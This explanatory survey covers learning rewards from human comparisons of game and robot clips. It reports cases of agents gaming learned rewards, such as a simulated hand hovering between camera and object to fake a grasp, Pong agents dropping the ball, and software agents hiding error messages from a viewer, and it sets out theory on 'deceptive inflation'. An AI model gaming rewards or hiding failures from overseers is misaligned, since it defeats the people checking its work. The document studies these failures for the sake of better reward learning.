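People sometimes prefer the lower-scoring clip even when they can see the scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robot study, five volunteers saw each clip's total reward and could use it as a tiebreaker. In some of the comparisons the paper describes, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a robot can score well while looking clumsy or indirect. A clumsy but high-scoring movement may have low regret as well as high partial return, so these choices may reflect a different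 goal from the official one. Neither regret nor partial return corrects for that difference if the program calculates it from the official reward.

### What annotators rewarded in Atari games

The 2017 instructions came close to asking contractors to judge partial return, the total reward earned within a clip. They told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", judge only what they saw, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. However, the guides to individual games sometimes went beyond the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and only the bricks earn points, but the guide also told contractors to look for the paddle hitting the ball.

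The contractors' instructions for Enduro were to favour passing cars and mark down being passed. They also rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which is a form of reward shaping, and their agent beat the one trained on the score. An agent that steers at random seldom passes anyone, but it often gets a little closer to a car or falls a little further behind, so the contractors nearly always have a reason to prefer one clip. The shaping probably did no harm, because the agent couldn't collect the reward for approaching the same car again without first falling back, which the contractors would dislike.

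The 2018 experiments produced one similar success, in Beamrider, where Ibarz and colleagues think implicit shaping by the annotator probably helped. When they plotted the learned reward against the game's own reward, the two did not match in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games in which human answers led to worse play than synthetic ones.

In Pong and Breakout, the annotator gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. A hit usually helps in both games, but after a miss, the game restarts with a ball that is easy to hit. If the learned reward is 1 for a hit and −0.5 for a miss, dropping the ball and then hitting the next one earns 0.5, even though in Pong the miss gives the opponent a point. Ibarz and colleagues report that their agents sometimes dropped the ball for this reason.

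In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the explorer died. The game's score doesn't penalise death, and reaching the key means taking risks. Suppose one attempt in 20 reaches the key, which is worth 10 points, and the rest end in death. With no penalty for death, the average attempt earns 0.5 points, so trying is worthwhile. If each death loses 1 point, the average falls to −0.45 and standing still becomes the better choice. The agent did become passive, although random labelling errors also contributed to the poor result.

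The instructions may have contributed to the problem. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only visible outcomes, as contractors had been told in 2017. If they also passed on the 2017 advice to treat deaths as bad, the annotator was following it.

People also overlooked small differences in reward. In Q*bert, human labels did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, while synthetic labels did. But over longer stretches of play, the rewards learned from both kinds of label matched the game's reward well.

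None of these experiments tested whether the regret formula fits the contractors' answers, so any connection between the two is an interpretation. Enduro fits regret well, since getting closer to a car improves the agent's situation before it earns any points. Pong and Breakout fit less well. If the annotator had judged by regret under the game's score, and the network had learned the advantages exactly, the agent would never have gained by deliberately missing the ball, because trying to hit it is the better action. Ibarz and colleagues' explanation that people wanted to teach something other than the score fits these two games better.

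### Reward pits

In games where rewards are hard to find, agents got stuck when the annotator favoured exploration in particular directions, as described above. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". Human annotators might be expected to help most in these games, because they can recognise a promising direction.

A likely explanation is that the viewer meant "keep going" and the network learned "this is a good place to be". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this kind of confusion with a simple model. In a version with invented numbers, a treasure worth 20 points lies behind a doorway, and each step in the doorway loses the agent 1 point. Getting back to the doorway after taking the treasure takes about 100 steps. An agent that goes through each time earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

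Suppose viewers like to see the agent reach the doorway, and the learned reward for standing there becomes 1. Collecting the treasure earns 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while waiting in the doorway earns 1 per step. The agent therefore waits and loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion between reward and value can have this effect when the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also show how the confusion can arise if people judge clips by bootstrapped return but the program models their choices using partial return.

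This result is much worse than the one Knox and colleagues found, because here the network learns a value instead of an advantage. A value rewards the agent for being in the doorway whatever it does next, while an advantage gives no reward for waiting there, since going through is the better action. The reward network in the 2018 experiments received only recent pictures, not the agent's action, which may have made it more likely to reward places than moves.

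Marklund and colleagues illustrate their argument with one of the 2018 agents, which stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. This example is weak evidence about human viewers because the agent's reward apparently came from synthetic labels, which a program produces by comparing scores. The program has no expectations about the future, so the network must have come to reward the ladder in some other way.

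A human trainer might escape a reward pit by withdrawing approval once the agent has learned a step. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes this as a useful strategy in which the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticises it later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour, so the same action can get different feedback as the learner improves.

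Stored comparisons make it harder for an annotator to revise earlier judgments. The 2018 program kept every answer, so hundreds of early choices in favour of approaching a ladder would still have counted after the annotator had grown tired of seeing the agent stand beside it. The 2017 program limited how many Atari answers it stored, so old approval would eventually stop counting, though neither experiment tested whether such a limit prevents reward pits.

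## What can a short clip hide from the person judging it?

An annotator who judges exactly as the formula assumes can still choose the worse clip if the difference isn't visible. Some quantities never appear on the screen, some consequences come after the last frame, and some events happen off camera.

### Forces nobody can see

The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments normally lose reward for using large torques, the turning forces in their joints. A robot that uses a lot of force can look much like one that uses little, so annotators could hardly have taught this penalty by comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues removed it because a reward that depends on something people can't see is a poor stand-in for their preferences. This made the test fairer, but the robots' scores no longer measure how much force they used.

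Many games track quantities such as fuel, the wear on a weapon or a guard's level of suspicion. If the designer cares about one that has no visible effect, comparing more clips won't help.

### After the last frame

In Q*bert, jumping off the side of the pyramid is very bad, but the contractors had to judge only what they saw, so a clip that ended in mid-jump would look fine to them.

This cut does not always matter, because other clips will show the fall. The reward network can learn from them to give falling a low reward, and reinforcement learning can then trace that low reward back to the jump. The information is lost when the later clip also looks harmless. Suppose a character uses its last key on a cupboard and reaches a locked exit five minutes later. One clip shows the cupboard opening and another shows the character standing at the exit, and an annotator who sees either clip alone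 has no reason to mark it down.

The Q*bert agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing. The result is only weak evidence that clips hide delayed consequences, because the program that produced the synthetic labels didn't look beyond the end of the clip either, yet the agent trained on those labels did much better. The clips therefore contained enough information, and people probably had trouble reading it.

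### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an article about the same research, describes the best-known case of a misleading view. A simulated robot had to grasp an object, and people judged videos of its attempts. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

People approved of clips that looked like a grasp, and training made the movements in those clips more common. This could happen without the robot knowing that anyone was watching. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The article does not report how often people were wrong before or after the change.

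The "can't tell" button offers some protection against missing evidence. In a pendulum-balancing task, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to expect many such answers, because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. But the button only helps if viewers notice that something is missing, and people who thought they had seen a grasp had no reason to press it.

Experiments with synthetic labels can't reveal this problem if the program reads the object's true position from the simulator, but AI models that judge video can make the same kind of mistake as people. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some videos showed convincing movements without the intended effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that did not flip. Others showed a robot handling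 the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. Three evaluators gave at least half of these failures a final score as high as a typical completed attempt would get, while three others rarely did. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake.

### What the viewer believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of what training does when viewers see only part of what happened. Several different runs of a game, *s*, can produce the same video, *o*. The viewer's belief, *B*(*s* | *o*), is the probability they give to each run after seeing the video. If *G*(*s*) is the true total reward of a run, the viewer values the run at

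*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′)

where *o* is the video of *s* and the sum covers every run *s*′ that might have happened. The viewer then chooses between two videos by the usual Bradley-Terry formula, using these values.

Standard training assumes that the viewer saw everything. If a given run always produces the same video and comparisons are unlimited, training recovers *G*_obs up to an added constant. The agent therefore maximises *J*_obs, the average of *G*_obs over the runs its policy produces, instead of *J*, the average of *G*.

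On any one run, the viewer may overestimate the true reward by *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*) or underestimate it by *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's runs and define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: average overestimation is higher, and so is *J*_obs. The policy looks better than the truth, and training favours it.
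- Overjustification: average underestimation is lower, but so is *J*. The policy corrects a bad impression at a real cost.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that a policy that maximises *J*_obs but not *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximises *J* but not *J*_obs.

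On every run, *G*_obs − *G* equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, so for every policy *J*_obs − *J* equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises *J*_obs and lowers *J*, so this difference must grow. That means overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. A rise in overestimation with a higher *J*_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation with a lower *J* is overjustification.

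This result applies to complete runs and perfectly optimised policies, and it does not show how much true reward the agent loses. It also assumes that viewers calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but optimistic, and they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. Removing the reward network doesn't help, because the same argument covers methods that train a policy directly on preferences.

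### A trap behind a pillar

Suppose a game character has to disarm a trap behind a pillar, where the camera can't see. An attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns 10 points. A failed attempt causes an explosion, which the viewer sees, and loses 10 points. The character can also wait behind the pillar and walk on, which leaves the trap armed and earns nothing. Or it can disarm the trap and then carry the fuse out to the camera, which takes time and reduces the reward for success to 7 points.

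When the character comes out quietly without a fuse, it may have disarmed the trap or only waited. A viewer who assigns probability *q* to disarming values a quiet run at 10*q*. The table shows each policy's true average return, followed by the average return as judged by a trusting viewer (*q* = 0.8) and a suspicious one (*q* = 0.2).

| Policy | True return | To the trusting viewer | To the suspicious viewer |
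|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm out of sight | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Wait out of sight | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Disarm and show the fuse | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Disarming the trap out of sight is the best policy, with an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The trusting viewer values a quiet run at 8, so this policy looks worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, while waiting, which always produces a quiet run, looks worth 8. An agent trained on this viewer's choices will therefore learn to wait, which is deceptive inflation. This also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the viewer underestimated successful disarming and the true return has fallen, even though the character makes no effort to prove what it did.

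The suspicious viewer values a quiet run at only 2, so showing the fuse looks best to that viewer. The agent gives up 2.4 points of true return to prove what it did. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation, because the viewer now sees exactly what happened.

The agent switches from waiting to showing the fuse when *q* falls below 0.36. Disarming out of sight never looks best at any value of *q*, because waiting gets the same credit without the risk of a visible explosion.

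Lang and colleagues tested this pattern on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installed software and the viewer saw only a log. Depending on the viewer's beliefs, the agent learned to hide error messages in one task and to produce needlessly long logs in the other. The agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the second task.

### Longer clips and more cameras

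A longer clip can include the landing after a jump, but it takes longer to judge, so the annotator gives fewer answers per hour. It still doesn't show torque, or a trap that stays behind the pillar. The 2026 tests of clip length with SP3O, described earlier, don't show how much people gain from longer clips, because the simulated evaluators used the true reward.

Another camera angle would have exposed the gap between the robot hand and the ball. A game engine can usually draw the same moment from any angle, so the main burden is again on the annotator's attention. In a 2026 study of AI judges, Liang and colleagues found that more than a third of the single camera views in their benchmark did not fully show what was needed to judge the task. When they replaced a sufficient view with a poorer one, nearly every AI judge got worse at telling progress from setbacks. One model's score fell from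 0.57 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect.

Extra cameras helped five evaluators that accept each view as a separate input. They did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with a sufficient main view alone. Another evaluator, which received all the views tiled in one picture, did not improve. None could report that the evidence was insufficient. When a view did not show the task at all, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

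How a program combines the views matters. *RMTL* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper may hide the cube it is handling. An AI judge gave substantially different scores to six views of the same instant, and the method trains the robot on the average score. Averaging smooths out the disagreement, but if only one camera can see a gap between the gripper and the cube, its score counts no more than any other.

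Another option, which requires less video, is to show each run from one randomly chosen angle. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that scores how well a video matches a description of the task. It trained simulated humanoid robots on a mixture of this feedback and the task's own reward. Using four angles instead of one side view raised the average return by 96 to 98 points out of 1,000 in three tasks, including running and sitting down. One view was enough for standing.

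These gains are uncertain, because each result comes from three training runs and each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the single-view results. A well-chosen fixed angle can also beat random angles, as in the running task, where one scored 875 and the random angles scored 749. In the sitting task, the side views worked better than the front and back views because they showed the robot's distance from the chair, but random angles scored slightly higher than the side views. Random angles are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which view matters. If hovering in front of a ball looks like a grasp from only one angle in four, most comparisons will show that it is not one.

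### A map or a readout beside the video

A map can show what is happening outside the frame, and a readout can show fuel, torque or whether a trap is still armed. Both require the designer to know which hidden facts matter, and one reason for judging clips was to avoid having to know this in advance. If a quantity is already known and easy to measure, the designer can write a penalty for it and use comparisons for the rest. A readout is more useful than a penalty when the right amount depends on the situation, such as how much fuel to burn to escape a pursuer.

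The closest test of a readout is the delivery-van experiment in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people each clip's partial return or regret. The numbers shifted people's choices, and the rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. Near-optimal meant achieving more than 90 percent of the possible improvement over a random policy. With the largest sets of comparisons, the partial-return group only matched the control group.

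This shows that people use extra information even when nobody tells them to. It is weaker evidence that showing a fuel gauge or a map would help, because the study's numbers came from the true reward and summarised exactly what the program had to learn. A viewer who sees a fuel gauge still has to decide how much the fuel matters.

### Modelling what the viewer can see

The designer can also leave the video as it is and change how the program interprets the answers. In the trap example, suppose comparisons show that the trusting viewer values a quiet run 8 points above one in which the character openly walks past the trap. If the program is given this viewer's 0.8 probability that the character disarmed the trap in the quiet run, it can solve 0.8*x* = 8 to find that disarming the trap is worth 10 points more than leaving it armed. This assumes that ignoring the trap is equally bad whether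 or not the viewer sees it.

Without the open run, the answers establish only that 0.8 times the value of disarming plus 0.2 times the value of waiting equals 8. Values of 10 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 5 and 20, which would make waiting the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the ambiguity and prove that it can persist even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the viewer. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

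They tried this correction in four settings of their software tasks. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the viewer's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the viewer's answers left too much undetermined to identify the best policy. The theory predicted the same problem in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The viewer was a program whose beliefs were known exactly, so the test shows that the correction can work but not that anyone could apply it to a real annotator.

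Nobody watching a game keeps a probability for every possible run, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling only the features a viewer believes are present, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The viewer's rating is then each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the viewer believes it is present, added up over all the features. If the program has information that a viewer mistook hovering for a grasp, it can credit the approval to grasping and give hovering no reward.

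The program still needs a way to find out what the viewer believed. Lang and Forré prove that it can use a broader model in place of the viewer's exact list of features. This works if a linear formula that agrees with the viewer's beliefs can translate the model's features into the viewer's, and if those beliefs vary enough across all the videos to separate the features. They propose building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, but their work includes no experiments.

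A studio could get some of the same benefit by checking a sample of clips more thoroughly. Lang and colleagues mention combining many low-effort judgements from partial views with a few high-effort ones from full information. In the trap example, a tester could pause the game after some of the quiet runs and look behind the pillar.

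## What goes wrong when an agent maximises the learned reward?

Even an annotator who sees everything and makes no mistakes judges only a few thousand clips. The reward network has to estimate the reward in all other situations, and the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest estimated reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches situations that the earlier clips did not show.

The network's errors do not cancel out because the agent searches for the highest estimate, which favours behaviours the network overvalues. Suppose a good behaviour is worth 2 points, and the network values it correctly because annotators saw it often. Another 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours are worth nothing, and the network's estimates for them are too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of these estimates will typically be about 3.2, so the agent will choose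 a worthless behaviour over the good one. With only ten unfamiliar behaviours, the highest estimate would average about 1.5, and the agent would usually choose the good behaviour. A more thorough search therefore makes the failure more likely, even if the network stays the same.

If the learned reward for a behaviour is too low, the agent avoids that behaviour. Few new clips then show it, so people may never notice the mistake.

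### Endless rallies

In one 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The labels were synthetic, so careless annotators can't have caused this.

The researchers attribute this to the agent visiting different situations as it learns, so that a network fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so its clips presumably show many lost points and very few won ones. The network can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but it learns little about winning one. If a lost point earns -1 and everything else earns 0, the agent can do no better than a rally that never ends. In this case,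 the network's mistake would be to underestimate the reward for winning a point.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the most successful run of each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The task should have been easier, since the reward was good from the beginning and no longer changed, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had learned alongside their reward networks. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. In the runs they plotted for these three games, the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed.

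Ibarz and colleagues think poor timing makes some learned rewards exploitable. Their networks matched the game's reward less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, which suggests that some rewards came slightly too early or too late. An agent can exploit an early reward by waiting just short of the goal, like the agent in the doorway in the earlier example. But early reward may also have helped the simulated robots in the 2017 study learn faster.

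In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of questions but kept the number of comparisons the same. When its total practice rose from 1 million to 8 million steps, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the reward learned from its clips ran worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent's clips show too little bad running, so the network has little evidence about how a new agent, which starts out running badly, can learn to run well. They trained 50 new agents at each level of practice, so this result is firmer than the Atari one.

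In a smaller test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards for parts of the other room, which appeared in few clips. New agents trained on a single network had mixed results, and many earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original agent. The frozen Atari rewards each came from a single network, so averaging might have helped there too. However, the two-room test was far simpler than any Atari game.

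A studio that needs one agent for one finished game can keep the agent and throw away the learned reward. But if an update adds a weapon or moves a wall, the agent may need retraining, and the old reward may not be good enough to retrain it with.

### Right about the clips, wrong about the goal

A network can also predict choices well by relying on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the clips, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

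To get runs of varying quality, the researchers took an expert agent and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They then compared every possible pair of 324 whole runs, which gave 52,326 synthetic labels. They trained a reward network on these labels, then trained a new agent on the network's reward for a million steps with no further comparisons. The last column of the table shows the total reward that the network predicted for this agent and for one trained on the true reward.

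| Task | Test choices predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted reward, learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 / 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 / 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 / 10 |

In all three tasks, the network gave more reward to the agent that succeeded less often. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased the learned reward as intended, and the problem was the reward itself.

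The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training runs, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, and the network had learned to give a small bonus for speed. No training run contained such fast spinning, so the bonus could grow very large. In the feeding task, nearly every training run approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot therefore earned more by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

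Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

- **Irrelevant measurements.** In the reaching task, the network received joint angles and speeds that had no bearing on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the agent, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant measurements did not help, because the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the network needed.
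- **Label noise.** The researchers gave their simulated annotator four of the B-Pref faults described earlier, one at a time, including wrong answers 10 percent of the time. The networks still predicted test choices well, but the agents became much worse. Some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy trained worse agents than others with 98.5 percent.
- **Missing information.** When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward.

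Scratching was the hardest task to fix. It requires touching the right spot, moving far enough between touches and not pressing too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to work this out, but it still failed after the researchers added more comparisons, made it larger and removed irrelevant measurements. Performance improved greatly once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had happened. A studio may be able to supply a similar input, since game engines often already record events such as hits or pickups.

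These networks worked from lists of measurements instead of video, and the comparisons covered whole runs, which makes it harder to tell which moment mattered. The problem also depends on the task. For a two-legged runner, whose true reward is mostly forward speed, the learned reward was clearly misleading only when it was trained on the smallest set, which had 780 comparisons.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid games that each contain a deliberate false clue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water coincides with success, so a network may learn to reward still water. The agent can then collect this reward by standing still anywhere. In another game, most of the keys the agent must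 fetch are yellow during training, but they can be any colour in the test.

Results for the standard method varied widely because the real goal was learned in some training runs and the clue in others. In a game with a strip of lava to cross, its average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' own method sorts whole runs of play into one ranking, choosing which run to place by how much its position should teach the network. With the same number of comparisons, it averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Its average was higher than the standard method's in all six games, but each result comes from five training runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also expect the method to be sensitive to wrong answers.

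### What a low error guarantees

Every network in the table on the robot tasks would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but passing does not always guarantee a good policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a small enough average error does guarantee one if the training data cover every action in every situation. But for any fixed error above zero, there are training data that allow a network to stay within that error and still train a bad policy. This can happen when a bad policy keeps to situations and actions that are rare enough in the data.

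A short calculation shows why both halves are true. Let ε be the network's average error per step on the training data, and let *p* be the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination of situation and action. The error on that combination contributes *p* times its size to the average, so it can't be larger than ε/*p*. The network can therefore overrate one policy and underrate another by at most ε/*p* per step each, and an agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted reward loses at most

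2ε / *p*

per step compared with the best policy. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001. If the rarest combination makes up a tenth of the data, the agent loses at most 0.02 per step. If it makes up a millionth, the limit is 2,000, which guarantees nothing. In an Atari game, most possible screens never appear in a clip at all.

Accuracy at predicting choices has the same weakness. If one clip in 1,000 shows a certain exploit, about one pair in 500 contains it, so a network that gets all those pairs wrong can still predict 99.8 percent of choices correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives the same warning about language models, whose reward networks also learn from one set of outputs and then score another.

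Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems can remain even when the agent is penalised for straying from familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty, using a second network to estimate how far the agent had moved from the training data. Performance got worse at every penalty strength they tried, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the second network as well. They did not update that network during training, and doing so might work better.

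### Asking questions throughout training

The main remedy is to keep asking for comparisons while the agent learns. Any exploit the agent discovers then appears in the clips, and an annotator marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the reward. When comparisons continued, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but then recovered.

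This is encouraging evidence from nine games, but most of the labels came from a program that read the score, so an exploit could not get a favourable label just by looking good. When people do the labelling, the remedy works only if the exploit appears in the clips and they can recognise it.

Annotators may not see a rare exploit in time to correct it. Under the fullest 2018 schedule, the program requested comparisons of roughly five pairs of clips per 100,000 steps late in training, or ten clips out of a possible 4,000. Ten random clips will almost certainly include an exploit that takes up half of the agent's play, but they have only about a 10 percent chance of including one that takes up 1 percent. Even when an annotator catches the exploit, the new answer is added to more than 6,000 older ones. An exploit that takes a second but earns a very large predicted reward could therefore last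 a long time. Showing annotators the clips with the highest predicted reward, as well as random ones, should help them find such exploits sooner.

Subtle exploits can appear in every clip without looking wrong. For example, two seconds of an endless Pong rally look like competent play. If an agent has already settled into such rallies, most new pairs will show two rallies and the person comparing them will call a tie, which does not teach the network that scoring is better. The person may also mistake an exploit for success, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, and further comparisons then raise its predicted reward.

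In two experiments, continuing to ask for comparisons was not enough, even with synthetic labels. In what they describe as a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons of the latest agent's runs and then training both the reward network and the agent further. The reward network still predicted choices well, but the agent still performed poorly.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports the other result. In one task, an agent in a garden earns a reward the first time it visits each tomato. The agent was trained with a version of the 2017 method. After 1,800 comparisons, the network had been trained on many pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was preferred, and it gave a reward whenever the agent was at a tomato, so the agent stayed at one. As more comparisons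 arrived, the agent's performance rose and fell instead of steadily improving, so a designer who stopped collecting them at the wrong moment would have had a poor agent.

### Reasons and repairs

Some recent methods are designed so that each choice rules out more false explanations of what the person prefers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds a short reason to each choice. In one simulated task, the robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A network that learned from camera images and choices, without the reasons, predicted 83 percent of new choices correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 17 percent, well below chance, because the network had learned to prefer red.

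With the new method, a language model turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space of numbers that the network uses to describe a run. The method splits each description into a part along this direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the choice and adds a penalty when the remainder gives the two runs different rewards, so colour is less likely to explain the choice.

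When the network learned two tasks together, one with a large red cube and the other with a large blue one, picking accuracy after the swap was 71 percent with reasons and still 17 percent without. With four tasks it was 96 percent with reasons and 53 percent without, so more varied training also helped. Giving reasons has an advantage over collecting counterexamples by hand, because the annotator doesn't need to know which false clue is present. But here a program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and the reasons were always correct, whereas a person might write only that one run looked better.

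*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) addresses similar false clues in language models, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Its method made reward networks more accurate on unfamiliar tasks, but the tests did not include games.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead start from a hand-written reward and use comparisons to correct it. Each round compares runs of the agent trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, which in a game might be an existing scripted character. The method discourages changes where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, and where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the losing run's reward over raising the winner's.

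Suppose an agent can do A, B or C. Their written rewards are 10, 8 and 5, but their true values are 0, 9 and 4. The agent chooses A and the reference policy chooses C. One comparison shows that C is better than A, so the method lowers A's reward below 5, and the agent switches to B, the best of the three. But suppose there is also an option D, truly worth 12 but with a written reward of 3. The agent will never try it, because B already beats the reference policy and nothing prompts another correction.

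The researchers prove a guarantee with the same limit, that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that annotators judge by regret without errors, that they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. The experiments did not meet these conditions because their synthetic labels followed total reward and included random errors.

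They tested the method on the tomato garden and on simulations of traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic rules. After two rounds, it did much better than every rival method except in the traffic task, where one rival matched it. It still needed many comparisons, from 361 per round in the garden to 6,241 in the pandemic task. When agents were trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

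## Can designers use clips to set an agent's style?

Most of the agents described so far had to learn a whole task from comparisons. But a game studio may only want to change how a competent agent plays. In that case, the agent can learn the task from a written reward or from recordings of players, and the designer's choices between clips only need to convey the style.

### An agent that hugged the walls

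In 2021, Aytemiz and colleagues tried this division of labour with their clip-judging prototype at Microsoft Research. Their agent had to reach a blue circle behind two walls in a simple two-dimensional world. It earned reward for getting closer to the circle quickly, so it took the shortest path and dragged along the walls. The researchers acted as a designer who wanted a more central path, closer to how a person might move.

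The usual fix is to write a penalty for being close to a wall. According to Microsoft Research, too heavy a penalty keeps the agent too far from the walls, and even extensive tuning may not produce the intended movement, because distance from the walls is only part of what the designer has in mind. The prototype used clips instead:

1. An engineer trains the agent on the task with an ordinary written reward.
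2. The agent plays, and the program shows the designer pairs of clips.
3. The designer picks the clip that is closer to the intended style, or answers that they are even.
4. A style network learns from these answers to rate how much of the style each situation shows.
5. The agent trains further on the task reward plus the style reward, then produces new clips for the designer.

The engineer and the designer can therefore work separately, and one trained agent can be the starting point for several styles. Adding each new style also takes much less computation than training an agent from scratch.

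The agent reached the intended behaviour after 50 comparisons, while the backflipping hopper had needed 900. Success meant keeping a large enough average distance from the nearest wall and still reaching the circle in an acceptable time. Fifty answers with three options each convey at most 79 bits, which was enough because the agent already knew how to navigate. Microsoft Research expects more complex styles and games to need more than 50 comparisons.

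This test was easy in one respect because the researchers could measure the style as a distance, which means they could also have written a reward for it. Nobody has such a measurement for "stealthy", and the researchers did not try that style with the prototype.

### When the agent ignored the goal

The agent's total reward was a weighted sum, *A* × style reward + *B* × task reward. When the researchers first added the style reward, it outweighed the task reward and the agent failed to navigate. With badly chosen weights, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls instead of the circle.

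As in the CoastRunners lagoon, the agent could get more reward by repeatedly collecting a small amount than by finishing. The designer may have judged every pair of clips sensibly, since an agent in open space looks better than one scraping along a wall.

Reducing *A* removes the failure, but reducing it too far leaves no visible change in style. Each attempt to find the balance can take hours of training. Aytemiz and colleagues therefore turned to potential-based reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had proved that this kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind may change it unless more is known about the task.

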